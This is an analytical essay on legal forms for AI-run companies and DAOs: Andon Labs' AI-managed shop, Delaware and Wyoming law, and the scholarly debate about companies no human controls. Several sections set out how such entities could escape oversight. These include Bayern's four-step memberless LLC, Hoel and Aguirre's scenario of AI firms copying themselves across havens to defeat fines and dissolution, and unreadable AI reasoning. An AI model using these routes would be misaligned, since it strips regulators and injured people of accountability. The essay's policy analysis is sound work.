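# Legal havens for AI-run companies and decentralized organizations

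## What a company charter gives a small group, and why it can be obtained elsewhere

A legal entity is an organization that the law treats as able to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued in its own name. Companies are the most common kind. A state creates a company by registering it, and that registration is the company's charter. Founders usually register where they live, but few countries require this, and many American states and a number of small countries sell charters to people who will never visit. Some of those jurisdictions now have legal forms for groups that use software to manage their money and votes, and lawmakers in a few places have proposed forms for companies that an AI system would manage. A haven is a jurisdiction that offers outsiders a legal form, or secrecy, on easier terms than their own country does. Major powers have forced some havens to close, the best-known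 case being Swiss bank secrecy, and have tolerated others for decades. Whether they tolerate the new forms will depend partly on what a charter does for its holders and partly on what those holders still need from others.

### A shop with an AI manager

Since April 2026, an AI agent called Luna, a language model with tools for acting on its own, has run Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents by giving them real businesses, leased the premises for three years and gave Luna $100,000, a company card, an internet connection and one instruction to open a profitable shop. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a blog post in Luna's name, lists a bank account among the agent's tools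 and mentions orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards that no human approved first.

Andon Labs Inc. legally owns Andon Market, although the shop's website carries the line "I'm an AI — and I own this store." Luna, the shop's AI CEO, repeated that claim in Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*, but when the reporter asked about pay, it described the shop as "fully owned by Andon Labs Inc." American law does not count software as a person, so Luna cannot own property, and the stock belongs to the company whose money bought it. Andon Labs is also the tenant; SFist (2026) quoted its co-founder Lukas Petersson as saying the team had helped Luna with the lease and permits. The company is the employer too, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*. When the shop dismissed a worker in August for being late to 17 of 23 shifts,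 Luna recommended the dismissal after Andon Labs had told it to look up its own attendance policy, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

The orders Luna places are still contracts. Under California's Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a program can form a contract without any individual being aware of it, and the contract binds whoever put the program to work. The same principle applies in lawsuits. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal heard a claim from a passenger whom Air Canada's website chatbot had misinformed about fares. According to Barry Sookman (2024), a Canadian lawyer, the tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the website, for which the airline was responsible.

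Andon Labs' second shopfront is a café in Stockholm managed by an AI agent called Mona. Emrah Karakaya, an economist at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology, asked AP (2026) who would be to blame if a customer got food poisoning there. The obvious defendant is the company that operates the café, whatever software it uses, but it is less clear that the company could pay. At the time, the café had less than $5,000 left of a starting budget of about $21,000. If its operator had owned nothing else, a sick customer might have won in court and collected very little.

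None of this makes Andon Labs an AI-run company, meaning a legal entity whose business decisions are made by an AI system, whoever owns it. It is an ordinary company run by people, and the shop is one of its projects. Delaware, the leading American state for company registration, requires a corporation's directors to be natural persons (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, *How to Count AIs*, 2026), although a draft bill there would let an AI agent manage a new kind of company. The shop has not been a commercial success so far. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a report in SFGate, a local news site, that the $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000 by September, a loss borne by Andon Labs alone. The software is improving, though. Luna started on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a photograph published in December in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* shows it on the much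 stronger Claude Fable 5.2. Andon Labs has also opened a waiting list for Pion, an agent that can run other people's businesses for them. Those people will need a legal entity for it to work through, and many of them will be groups of two or three.

### What the entity supplies

If three programmers go into business together without registering anything, most American states treat them by default as a general partnership, whether or not they meant to form one. Each partner is then personally liable for all the partnership's debts, including those another partner ran up.

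A chartered company owns the code, the inventory and the money itself, so a founder who divorces or goes bankrupt may lose a share in the company, but an outsider cannot take the company's equipment. Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman argued in *The Essential Role of Organizational Law* (2000) that this protection is the one benefit of a charter that people could hardly arrange for themselves, because the founders would need a waiver from every personal creditor that any of them has or will ever have. The company can also sue and be sued, and it signs contracts in its own name, so a landlord or supplier deals with one party instead of several founders. If a founder dies or leaves, the company keeps its lease and bank account.

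A charter also gives the group limited liability, which means that owners are not responsible for the company's debts beyond what they put in. This protects the founders of small companies less than people often suppose, because banks and landlords ask them for personal guarantees. It works best against people who had no chance to negotiate or did not think to ask for a guarantee, such as an injured customer, a cheated user or a small supplier. A small group needs limited liability more than anything else a charter provides, because without it creditors could pursue the founders' homes and savings. Limited liability also gives outsiders the most reason to object when the group has obtained its charter from a distant registry.

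The usual choice is a limited liability company (LLC), which its owners govern mostly by their own agreement. An LLC needs no board, and in most places it needs only one owner.

### The DAO, which had no charter

In 2016 a group of programmers tried to get much of this from software alone. They used smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that carry out transactions when their conditions are met. A group that handles its money and votes through such programs is called a decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, and the first famous one was named The DAO. Slock.it, a German startup, wrote most of its code and launched it on the Ethereum blockchain at the end of April. Buyers sent in ether, Ethereum's currency, in exchange for tokens, and within a month the pool held about 12 million ether, then worth some $150 million. The DAO had no charter, board or bank account. Token holders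 were to vote on project proposals in proportion to their holdings, and the program would pay for whatever they approved.

On 17 June an attacker exploited a fault in the function that let holders withdraw their share. The program sent the ether before reducing the holder's balance, so a second program could repeat the withdrawal many times before the balance changed. The attacker withdrew about 3.6 million ether, close to a third of the pool. Another rule in the code froze the withdrawn ether for 27 days. In that time Ethereum's developers wrote a change to the blockchain that moved the ether to a refund contract, and most of the people running the network adopted it. A minority refused and kept the original blockchain running with its own currency, Ethereum Classic.

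The DAO's software did part of a legal entity's work tolerably well. It held a common fund that no single member could ordinarily take, paid out by vote, and would have kept running if a member died. But The DAO could not rent an office or sue the thief, and its code could not limit its members' liability to outsiders, because courts decide that liability by law rather than by the program's rules. American courts have since held some similar groups to be general partnerships, whose members are personally liable for the group's debts. This gave later DAOs a strong reason to seek a charter.

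### Whose law governs a company registered abroad

A group can register a company far from where it operates because of the internal affairs doctrine, under which the law of the place of registration governs an entity's internal organization, wherever it operates. The standard reason for the doctrine, which the US Supreme Court gave in *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), is that a company might face contradictory demands if several states could each regulate the relations among its shareholders, directors and officers.

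Three programmers in Toronto can register an LLC in Delaware and sell a subscription app to consumers in Germany. They don't have to go to Delaware, because a local firm, called a registered agent, receives legal papers there for the LLC.

Delaware law decides how the three vote, how they share profits, what a manager owes the others and how a member can leave. It normally also decides whether a creditor of the LLC can reach the members personally, even when the creditor sues in Ontario or in Germany. (It does not excuse their own wrongs. A founder who personally defrauds a customer answers for the fraud, LLC or no LLC.)

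German consumers keep the protection of German and European consumer law, including a right to cancel most online purchases within 14 days, and can sue at home, even if the terms of service specify Delaware law. Germany charges value-added tax on the subscriptions. Canada taxes the profits because the company's central management and control is in a Toronto flat, which makes the company resident in Canada. If the app moves customers' money, the founders will probably need a payments licence for Germany and a registration with Canada's financial intelligence agency, and no Delaware filing replaces either.

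Jurisdictional arbitrage means choosing the jurisdiction whose rules suit you while doing business elsewhere. In this example, it let the members choose the rules for their liability and their dealings with one another, but had almost no effect on which consumer, tax and licensing rules applied to them.

A charter obtained elsewhere still depends on other countries' courts to recognize it. Several European countries traditionally applied the law of the place where a company is really run. The European Court of Justice limited this practice within the European Union in *Centros* (1999). A Danish couple had registered an English company, which never traded in England, to avoid Denmark's minimum capital requirement, and the court held that Denmark had to let it open a branch. Companies from outside the Union have no such guarantee. In 2008 Germany's Federal Court of Justice treated a Swiss company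 run from Germany as a German partnership, a status that leaves members personally liable. California applies some of its own shareholder rules to companies registered elsewhere whose business and owners are mostly Californian, but Delaware's courts have refused to accept this.

### Why jurisdictions compete for charters

Company registrations bring in fees and work for local lawyers, so states compete for them by changing their company law. This is called charter competition. Delaware has won it within the United States, where nearly 2.3 million businesses, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500, are registered in the state (Quinn 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*). Scholars have argued for half a century about whether this competition produces good law, and two articles from the 1970s still define the positions in that debate.

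In *Federalism and Corporate Law* (1974), William Cary, a Columbia law professor and former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, called the competition among states for company registrations a race to the bottom. Cary argued that managers choose the state of registration while shareholders bear the consequences. A state that depends on registration revenue will therefore write statutes to please managers, its judges will decide cases the same way, and any state that imposes stricter duties will lose companies to one that does not. Cary proposed federal minimum standards for large public companies. Congress never adopted them as a general code, though it has since regulated particular points.

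Ralph Winter replied in *State Law, Shareholder Protection, and the Theory of the Corporation* (1977) that Cary had left out the capital market. Investors can see where a company is registered, and they will pay less for its shares if the law there lets managers enrich themselves at shareholders' expense. Raising capital will then cost the company more than it costs its rivals, and a buyer may take it over and replace its managers. Managers therefore have reason to choose law that investors like, and states have reason to supply it. The evidence has not settled the dispute. Robert Daines found in 2001 that Delaware companies were worth somewhat more than similar ones elsewhere, but three years later Guhan Subramanian found that the premium had disappeared by the late 1990s.

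Cary and Winter were writing about shareholders whom managers might exploit. In a company of three friends, the owners are the managers, so that conflict mostly disappears. If a lax charter hurts anyone, it will be customers, creditors or a tax office. Winter's market mechanism gives them little protection because, unlike shareholders, they can't make up for the risk by buying shares at a discount. Cary's worry therefore seems the better guide to havens for small groups, if it is applied to outsiders instead of shareholders.

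### What a haven can and cannot grant

Supporters of new legal forms often appeal to the same competition. A Fortune (2026) commentary supporting Delaware's draft bill argued that AI-run business would move offshore and onto anonymous infrastructure that no court can reach unless it had a carefully designed legal home in the United States. That is plausible for the charter, but a charter is only one entry requirement, meaning something a group must obtain from a state, a bank or a licensing body before it can act. Recognition abroad and customers also count as entry requirements, since a business can do little without them.

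| What the group needs | Who decides | What a haven can do |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | The registering state | Grant it outright |
| Bank account | A bank, under its own regulator and the foreign banks that carry its payments | License local banks, but not make foreign banks deal with them |
| Licence for a regulated trade | Usually the regulator where the customers are | Grant one for its own territory |
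| Recognition by foreign courts | The courts of each country where the entity owns, contracts or sues | Seek treaties, and otherwise hope |
| Customers | Buyers, and the payment networks and app stores that reach them | Offer its own population, often a small one |

A company with anonymous owners usually has to reveal them when it opens a bank account. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, expects banks to identify a corporate customer's beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls it, even though the company's registry may not require any names. Dollar payments face a further check, since most dollar transfers between countries pass through a bank supervised by American regulators. Cryptocurrency can delay these checks. The DAO raised its $150 million without a bank account, and a group that receives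 and makes all its payments in tokens doesn't need one until it has to pay for something in ordinary money, such as rent on a shop.

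## Companies with no human in control: the legal argument and the warnings

Andon Labs can overrule Luna or switch it off, because people own and run the company. Legal scholars have asked for decades whether a company could exist in which nobody had that power. *Autonomous Corporate Personhood* (Reyes, 2021) revisits a 1986 story by the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen. A widget manufacturer called Personless Corporation grows, sells shares to the public and hires professional managers. Eventually it buys back all its stock, dismisses its employees and hands every management decision to computers. Dan-Cohen argued that the corporation's legal status would change little. It could still enforce its contracts, would still have to perform them, and could still support political candidates.

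Dan-Cohen used the story to ask what a corporation is. Since 2014, lawyers have argued about whether anyone could set up such a company today using the ordinary legal forms of an American state, and whether a government could then do anything about it.

### Bayern's company without members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, published a method in 2014 and defended it in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019). The method relies on the agreement by which an LLC's owners, called its members, govern it. This operating agreement can bind the LLC to do whatever a particular program decides, as long as a court could verify what the program decided. The method has four steps:

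1. A founder registers an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which it acts as the program determines.
3. The founder transfers to the LLC the machines the program runs on and any rights in its code.
4. The founder withdraws, leaving the LLC with no members.

The program is still legally the LLC's property. But the LLC can buy land, sign a lease or sue, and its operating agreement makes the program's decisions the LLC's decisions, so for practical purposes the program can do these things too. Bayern claims only this and does not address constitutional rights such as free speech.

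The program does not have to be intelligent. Bayern mentions a cloud-computing broker and an escrow agent as examples, and the 2014 article described a network of vending machines whose software pays people in Bitcoin to install and restock them. The LLC does need a way to answer lawsuits, because a court can enter a default judgment against a defendant that never appears. The founder could put a lawyer on retainer for this before leaving.

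Most of this is ordinary business law, and the main dispute is about the founder's exit. Single-member companies are now routine, though lawyers once considered them a loophole, and an LLC can clearly own a computer. Bayern argues that an agreement deferring to software in open-ended terms can be definite enough to enforce, because courts enforce much vaguer contracts and a drafter can make this one as precise as necessary.

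### Whether an LLC must have a member

Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes on AI, argued in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2019) that courts would not let an LLC continue after its last member left. New York's statute defines an LLC as an organization "of one or more persons", so in Scherer's view a company with no members is no longer an LLC. Scherer also pointed to provisions in other states that seem to require management by members or managers. Bayern thinks these textual arguments reflect a broader objection, that no legislature meant to let software run a company by itself and that courts will not read a statute to allow it.

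State statutes generally provide for dissolution when an LLC has no members left. New York gives the last member's legal representative 180 days to continue the company, but the operating agreement can set a different period. The uniform act that many states have copied allows 90 days. Its list of provisions that an operating agreement may not change omits the 90-day rule, so a founder could try to override the rule in the agreement before withdrawing.

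The statutory definitions Scherer cites only weakly support the objection. As Bayern points out, New York's definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and the same statute provides for a period in which an LLC has no members. Virginia's statute mentions LLCs that have no members when they come into existence, and it sets no default deadline for replacing the last member to leave. The uniform act defines a member-managed LLC as any LLC that is not manager-managed, so every LLC meets a requirement to be one or the other. Scherer also once inferred from the phrase "him or her" that New York managers must be human, although companies have managed other companies there for decades.

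The objection from purpose is harder to answer. A grace period is meant to let heirs sort out a dead owner's business, so it is poor evidence that the legislature would accept a permanent vacancy. A judge could apply the statute on temporary gaps as written and still refuse to recognize a company designed never to have an owner again. No appellate court appears to have decided the point. Bayern replies that one favourable state would be enough, because the internal affairs doctrine would lead other states to respect the company's internal arrangements.

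### Two LLCs that own each other

Bayern also has a version that avoids the argument about members. The founder registers two LLCs, A and B, and gives each an operating agreement that defers to the program. A then becomes a member of B, B becomes a member of A, and the founder withdraws from both. Each LLC now has exactly one member, so the rules on memberless companies never apply. Delaware's corporation statute stops a corporation from voting its own shares through another corporation that it controls, since directors could use such a loop to entrench themselves, but the typical LLC statute contains nothing similar. (Delaware's draft bill on AI-managed companies would bar one of them from owning another.)

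In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) doubts that the memberless version would work but accepts that the pair would. The pair may still be fragile, because if a state dissolved A, B would presumably lose its only member and face the same doubts as any other memberless company.

A company can also keep human members but make them powerless. In one of Bayern's examples, the founder pays 1,000 scattered strangers a nominal sum to become members, requires 990 of them to agree to any new business decision, and pays 20 of them to always vote no. More simply, four friends could agree that only a unanimous vote may interfere with the program, and sign side contracts promising not to ask a court to dissolve the company. This doesn't fully remove human control, since the four could still change their minds together, but it needs no untested reading of the statutes and lets them keep the profits.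 I expect real companies to look more like this than like the memberless LLC, whose founder has to give up the business to remove it from human control.

Outsiders would have trouble noticing any of these arrangements, because LLCs do not file their operating agreements with the state. Bayern adds that a founder could register a false name as the member. That would be a lie to the registry, so the example is better evidence of how little registries check than of what the law permits.

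Some lawyers welcome the prospect. In *Artificial Intelligence and Interspecific Law*, a 2023 essay in *Science*, Daniel Gervais and John Nay took the memberless LLC as a sign that entities not directed by humans may soon enter the legal system, and thought the system was readier for them than many people believe. They preferred giving AI agents a legal form to trying to ban powerful AI, mainly because injured people and regulators can take legal action against a company but not against software running on a blockchain with no legal entity behind it. They also wanted researchers to train AI agents to follow the law and to build other AI systems that check compliance. However, legal action against a company is only useful if it has assets that creditors can find.

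### LoPucki's four premises

LoPucki, a law professor at UCLA, thinks that the companies Bayern describes would be very dangerous. LoPucki defines an "algorithmic entity" as a legal entity in which a program makes the decisions without human participation and no human can any longer modify the program. Andon Market would not meet this definition. LoPucki expects such entities to do best in crime, because nobody can jail a program and it can copy or sacrifice itself without hesitation. A company would give the program a name to trade under and hide that no person was behind it.

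Not every founder would have criminal motives. LoPucki suggests that a donor might trust a program to carry out a charitable purpose more faithfully than a foundation would. Cost was still an obstacle in 2018, when LoPucki estimated that a computer able to run a modified copy of Watson, IBM's question-answering system, would cost $500,000 to $1 million. By contrast, Luna runs a shop using a model that anyone can rent.

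The argument that governments could not control these entities has four premises:

1. Programs can lawfully have exclusive control of LLCs and of most other kinds of legal entity in most countries.
2. An entity can move from one jurisdiction's law to another's quickly and easily.
3. Governments cannot tell who controls the entities they charter.
4. Governments compete to sell charters, so a government that bans control by programs will only send the business elsewhere.

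LoPucki concludes that no government can regulate algorithmic entities by itself, and that effective reform would have to end the competition for charters altogether.

**Lawful control.** The premise is too broad. A British company must have at least one human director, who must exercise independent judgment, and Delaware corporations need human directors too. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which draws on Australian law, describes corporate responsibility as ultimately tied to identifiable humans. Australian law defines a company officer to include anyone who takes part in the company's decisions or can significantly affect its finances, which might well cover a person who still sets the software's budget. A program would therefore need an LLC or a similarly flexible form. But the rest of LoPucki's argument needs only one such form in one willing jurisdiction. Refuting this narrower claim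 would take rulings in the main LLC states that such companies dissolve, or that the founder remains a member whatever the company's documents provide, and evidence that no other registry offers a substitute.

**Easy migration.** Many registries let a company transfer its registration and keep its property and contracts. This premise would be false if companies that moved to escape a rule usually lost their bank accounts, licences or recognition in foreign courts. Some surely do, and a shop can't take its building along, but an online business paid in cryptocurrency has much less to lose by moving.

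**Hidden control.** LoPucki noted in 2018 that a bill to make American companies name their owners had been before Congress for nine years. Congress passed such a law in 2021, but in 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. A registry that verified identities, and from which undercover buyers could not obtain an anonymous company, would be strong evidence against the premise that control can be hidden. But it would show only who owned a company, not whether software made its decisions. Three programmers could register under their real names and leave every decision to an AI agent. Under FATF's standards, a bank that can find no beneficial owner must identify the person who holds the senior management position. A memberless LLC would have no one to name unless it hired somebody.

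**Charter competition.** Company fees and taxes supplied 27% of Delaware's budget in 2004, and LoPucki expects states with so much revenue at stake to compete until no meaningful regulation is left. The best evidence against this would be a large registry that required human control and kept its customers. Delaware requires directors to be human and still leads the American market, but this is weak evidence because until recently hardly any customers wanted a nonhuman director. A few now do, and Delaware has a draft bill to accommodate them.

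Even if all four premises are true, they do not fully support the conclusion. They concern governments that grant charters, but the government of a country where a company does business has other powers. It could bar any company from trading, holding land or suing there unless a named person answered for it. LoPucki treats the rule that an entity is governed by the law of the place that chartered it, wherever it operates, as too entrenched to change. But that rule did not spare the Toronto programmers' Delaware LLC from German consumer law. LoPucki's argument is strong against a ban on forming algorithmic entities, but it works against a ban on doing business without a responsible human only as far as companies can hide who or what controls them. Against that second kind of ban, the argument depends almost entirely on the premise about hidden control.

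### Hoel and Aguirre's machine corporations

On 2 December 2026 Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist at Bicameral Labs, and Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against legal personhood for AI, released a working paper, *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026). They argue, partly from neuroscience, that current AI systems are unlikely to be conscious, and that any consciousness they did have would be of the wrong kind to support human-like rights. Their argument about companies does not depend on this. Companies have accumulated many of the rights of persons over several centuries, and Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, points out that an AI running a company would inherit them all, including the right to spend money on elections.

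Hoel and Aguirre call such companies machine corporations, or M-corps. *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) describes their main scenario. Thousands of M-corps register in the Marshall Islands, which already charters DAOs, and do business in the United States or the European Union. When a regulator goes after one of them, the group files court challenges all at once, moves whatever assets it can reach to sister companies, and registers new companies to hold them.

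A made-up example shows why this would weaken a fine. Suppose a fraud brings in $10 million, the regulator has a one-in-five chance of catching it, and the fine is $30 million. The expected fine is $6 million, so a company seeking only profit would go ahead. A human manager would also have to consider prison, but an M-corp has no manager to imprison. If the M-corp has already moved its takings to sister companies and kept only $100,000, the regulator can collect at most that amount from it, and the expected fine falls to $20,000.

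Dissolution is similarly less effective against an M-corp. When a state dissolves an ordinary firm, the staff leave and take their working knowledge with them, but a copy of an M-corp's software can carry on the same business through another company the next day, with the same records and skills.

Human fraudsters have long used chains of shell companies, and some legal remedies exist. Creditors can recover assets that a debtor moved to avoid paying, and courts sometimes treat several companies as a single business. These remedies are slow, and they require someone to trace the assets. Investigators often learn where the assets went from an accountant or director who cooperates to avoid prison. M-corps would have fewer such people, and adding another company to the chain would cost them little more than the registration fee. So Hoel and Aguirre are describing an old problem that copying would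 make easier to create and harder to investigate. Nobody has yet reported a group of companies that behaves as in their scenario.

They also expect trouble with evidence. A company's criminal guilt usually depends on what its employees intended. In an M-corp, the nearest equivalent would be the AI's reasoning logs, which according to Markovic could run to millions or billions of documents. I'm less worried about the volume than they are, because investigators can use AI to search the logs, and a written record of reasoning may be better evidence than an employee's memory. Unreadable logs would be a much bigger problem, and some developers are training models to reason in forms that people find hard to follow.

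Hoel and Aguirre mainly propose that every company chartered or operating in a jurisdiction have at least one identifiable human who really controls it and is responsible for what it does. Because this rule would also cover companies chartered elsewhere, a company could not avoid it by forming in another jurisdiction, as it could with a ban on formation. They would add a national registry that ties each AI agent to a human supervisor, a ban on AI reasoning that people cannot read, and heavier liability for developers whose opaque agents cause harm. They also suggest that FATF could revise its standards so that banks turn M-corps away.

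They admit they have not worked out how far one jurisdiction may go in restricting companies formed in another, or how to stop people from taking money to pose as the accountable human. The second problem could make the main remedy ineffective, since firms in many havens already rent out directors who do what the client tells them. Personal liability would make careful people refuse the job or charge much more for it, but it would do less to discourage someone with no assets who needs the fee.

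Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, take nearly the opposite view in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They argue that an AI able to own property and enforce contracts would have a reason to cooperate with people, because it would have something to lose by turning on them. The copying problem applies to their proposal too, because the proposal assumes that an AI that breaks the rules would actually lose what it owns.

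### Dissolving what the state has chartered

One reply to both warnings is that a state can dissolve any company it creates. Alexander and Simon (2026) make this point in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, while discussing whether legal rights for AI would prevent people from shutting down dangerous systems. They think such rights could be a real obstacle if the law ever recognized an AI as a natural person, with rights that no state may revoke. They see no such obstacle for an AI-run corporation, because the state's power to dissolve the corporation is already an off-switch.

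It is true that no M-corp could claim a legal right to survive, but the power to dissolve companies is more limited as a means of control. American officials usually need a ground such as fraud, abuse of the company's powers or unpaid fees, and the company may contest the case. A legislature has more freedom. States generally reserve the power to amend or repeal their company statutes, so a legislature could abolish a whole class of companies at once. This would address the copying problem far better than pursuing companies one at a time.

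But only the state that granted a charter can revoke it. California could seize the local property of a Marshall Islands company and forbid it to trade in the state, and the company would still exist. Dissolving a company also leaves its software running. A program that holds the keys to a cryptocurrency wallet can keep spending from it after the company is dissolved, although it could no longer sign a lease or defend property in court in the company's name. Losing those abilities would end a business like Andon Market but might hardly affect an online fraud.

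### Bans on AI personhood, and California's AB 316

At least four American states prohibit AI personhood, according to Markovic. Idaho passed its law in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. These statutes also cover animals, inanimate objects and parts of the natural environment, partly in response to campaigns for the legal rights of rivers and lakes. The Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs be people too* cites a June 2026 poll in which 77% of registered voters thought AI should always be treated as a tool under human control, and 11% thought advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood.

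These laws would probably not affect Bayern's LLC. They deny personhood to software, but Bayern's method doesn't depend on the software having it. The legal person is the LLC, which those states recognize like any other company, and the LLC owns the software and has agreed to follow its decisions. North Dakota's definition of a person, for example, includes organizations but excludes artificial intelligence. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 addressed the problem more directly by proposing to bar AI systems from serving as directors, officers or managers of a company. Even under such a rule, a human manager could approve whatever the software recommends, or the company could register in another state.

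California has dealt with liability instead. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law would stop a company from blaming its own software, as Air Canada appeared to do with its chatbot. It might also apply to a founder who set up the software, launched it and withdrew, because that person had at least used the system and perhaps modified it.

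AB 316 removes only that one defence. Defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it, and the injured person still has to prove the underlying claim. If the company has no assets and the founder has vanished, the only defendant with money may be the firm that developed the model. The injured person would then have to show that this firm was at fault for what an unrelated company did with its model.

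## Wyoming's laws for decentralized organizations

In April 2021 Wyoming's legislature passed a law that let a DAO register as a company under that name. LegiScan's *WY SF0038* (2021) lists final votes of 30 to 0 in the Senate and 48 to 5 in the House. The law took effect on 1 July and let a company make a smart contract its manager until the legislature amended it about eight months later to require human control. In 2024 the legislature added a separate legal form for large nonprofit groups. By then other states had begun to copy the first form.

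### The 2021 law

A DAO that registers under the law becomes an LLC with some extra rules, and Wyoming's ordinary LLC statute covers anything those rules don't. The Wyoming Legislature's *Wyoming Decentralized Autonomous Organization Supplement* (2021) lets anyone form one by filing articles of organization, the founding document that an LLC sends to the state. The founder does not have to be a member, but the company needs at least one member and a registered agent in Wyoming. Registration costs $100, followed by at least $60 a year, according to the Wyoming Secretary of State's FAQ, *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO)* (2021). Founders can live anywhere, so the three programmers in Toronto could use this form as easily as a Delaware LLC.

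The company's name must include "DAO", "LAO" or "DAO LLC". Its articles must give a public identifier for every smart contract it directly uses to manage or operate itself. The identifier is usually the contract's address on the blockchain, where anyone can look up its transactions. The founders must also warn members, in the articles or the operating agreement, that the company may reduce the duties owed to them and restrict their right to leave or sell their interests.

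By default, members have no fiduciary duties, meaning duties to put the interests of the company or the other members ahead of their own, but they must still deal with one another in good faith. Ordinary LLC law imposes fiduciary duties unless the members' agreement removes them. Wyoming's default makes sense for thousands of token holders who have never met, but it is riskier for three friends if only one of them can read the code.

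If the articles conflict with the smart contract, the smart contract prevails on almost everything. Suppose The DAO had been a Wyoming company whose articles limited each withdrawal to the holder's own share. The attacker could have argued that the code allowed repeated withdrawals and therefore overrode the articles. The other members could have replied that draining the pool was not in good faith, but they would have had to persuade a court.

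A DAO LLC dissolves when its members vote to dissolve it, when its fixed term ends, or when an event named in its code or articles occurs. It must also dissolve if it goes a year without approving a proposal or taking any action. For example, friends who bought a painting through a DAO LLC and kept it could lose their company this way.

### "Algorithmic" management and the 2022 amendment

The 2021 law let founders choose between a member-managed company and an "algorithmically managed" one. In an algorithmically managed company, the smart contract held the power to manage unless the company's documents provided otherwise. The law did not define "algorithmically managed". The Wyoming Legislative Service Office's *Decentralized autonomous organizations* gives the broadest reading, describing a company "algorithmically run or managed (in whole or in part)". This staff summary is not official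 evidence of what legislators intended.

As worded, the 2021 law probably allowed a company that no human controlled. A company needed at least one member, but that member could be another company, so two DAO LLCs could have owned each other, as in Bayern's scheme. The law also required an algorithmically managed company's smart contracts to be upgradeable, but it didn't require a human to hold the power to upgrade them. No court appears to have ruled on this question before the law changed.

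The Wyoming Legislature (2022) removed the choice that March. Members now manage the company, either alone or together with its smart contracts, and the articles must state how much of the management is algorithmic. Its smart contracts must all be upgradeable. A DAO must dissolve if all its members withdraw, or if it is "no longer under the control of at least one (1) natural person", and any interested party can ask a court to order the dissolution. The second ground is the amendment's most important change for AI-run companies, but the Wyoming Legislative Service Office's staff summary, *Decentralized autonomous organizations-amendments*, mentions both grounds only as "additional events that cause dissolution".

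The amendment rules out both the memberless company and the pair of companies that own each other, at least for companies that register as DAOs. It could still allow an AI-run company. A sole owner could let software make every decision but keep the power to replace the code, which would probably count as control even if the owner never used it. The law doesn't define control or specify how much of it one person must have. Although the law was written for DAOs, it would be hard to identify any one person who controls a DAO with 5,000 small token holders. A court might accept that the holders control it together, but the text leaves open whether joint control is enough.

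The human-control rule also applies only to LLCs registered as DAOs. The 2021 law included a provision leaving the rules for ordinary Wyoming LLCs unchanged, and the amendment kept that provision. A founder who wanted to try Bayern's method could leave "DAO" out of the name and register an ordinary LLC.

### Why few DAOs registered

Some of the sharpest criticism came from lawyers who worked with DAOs. *Wyoming's Legal DAO-saster*, by MetaLeX (the crypto lawyer Gabriel Shapiro's newsletter) and Sydney Abualy, then a law student, urged legislators to reject the 2021 bill. It argued that the bill solved no problem, since groups such as The LAO, an investment DAO, already worked well as Delaware LLCs with operating agreements that explained how members should use the code. It also argued that the bill added burdens ordinary LLCs avoid, such as having to publish the smart contract's address and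 dissolve after a year of inactivity.

It also did not resolve a problem with withdrawals. Many DAOs let a dissatisfied member leave with a share of the pooled funds. If the DAO then can't pay its debts, LLC law may require that member to return the money. Members who leave early might still keep their share, while those who stay have to deal with the creditors.

MetaLeX and Abualy called algorithmic management absurd. They wrote that a smart contract is a passive script that runs when somebody sends it a message, so the members decide and the code only counts their votes. That was a fair description of DAOs in 2021, but an AI agent like Luna can now decide what to buy and send the message itself. They also feared that courts would stop accepting DAOs organized as ordinary LLCs, which looks unlikely given the provision that protects ordinary LLCs. Their point about extra burdens has held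 up much better than either of these arguments.

Senator Chris Rothfuss, a Democrat who co-chairs the legislature's Select Committee on Blockchain, defended the law as a convenience in CoinDesk's *State Lawmaker Explains Wyoming's Newly Passed DAO LLC Law* (2021). The Federalist Society's *The Legal Status of Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* quotes him conceding that a technically minded contract lawyer could already have done everything in the law, but arguing that it made it "easier and cheaper" for a DAO to become an LLC. That helps a group that can't afford such a lawyer, but it does little for a DAO with millions of dollars and its own lawyers.

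Few DAOs have registered in Wyoming. Mondaq's *The Rise and Recognition of the DAO* reports that in July 2022 the law firm Kramer Levin counted about 466 DAO registrations in Wyoming, 49 registrations under Vermont's earlier blockchain law and fewer than five under Tennessee's. None of the best-known DAOs had registered in Wyoming by then. In May 2025 Colin Crossman, who directs the business division at the Secretary of State's office, told the Select Committee that the state had 472 active DAOs, according to the Wyoming Legislative Service Office's *Summary of Proceedings* (2025). No newer official count appears to be public. The 2022 figure may include companies that had already stopped operating, so the two counts aren't quite comparable, but they suggest that the number of DAOs in Wyoming has not grown rapidly. Blaszczyk's *Decentralized Autonomous Organizations and Regulatory Competition*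 cites a tracking site that listed more than 19,000 DAOs worldwide in October 2023.

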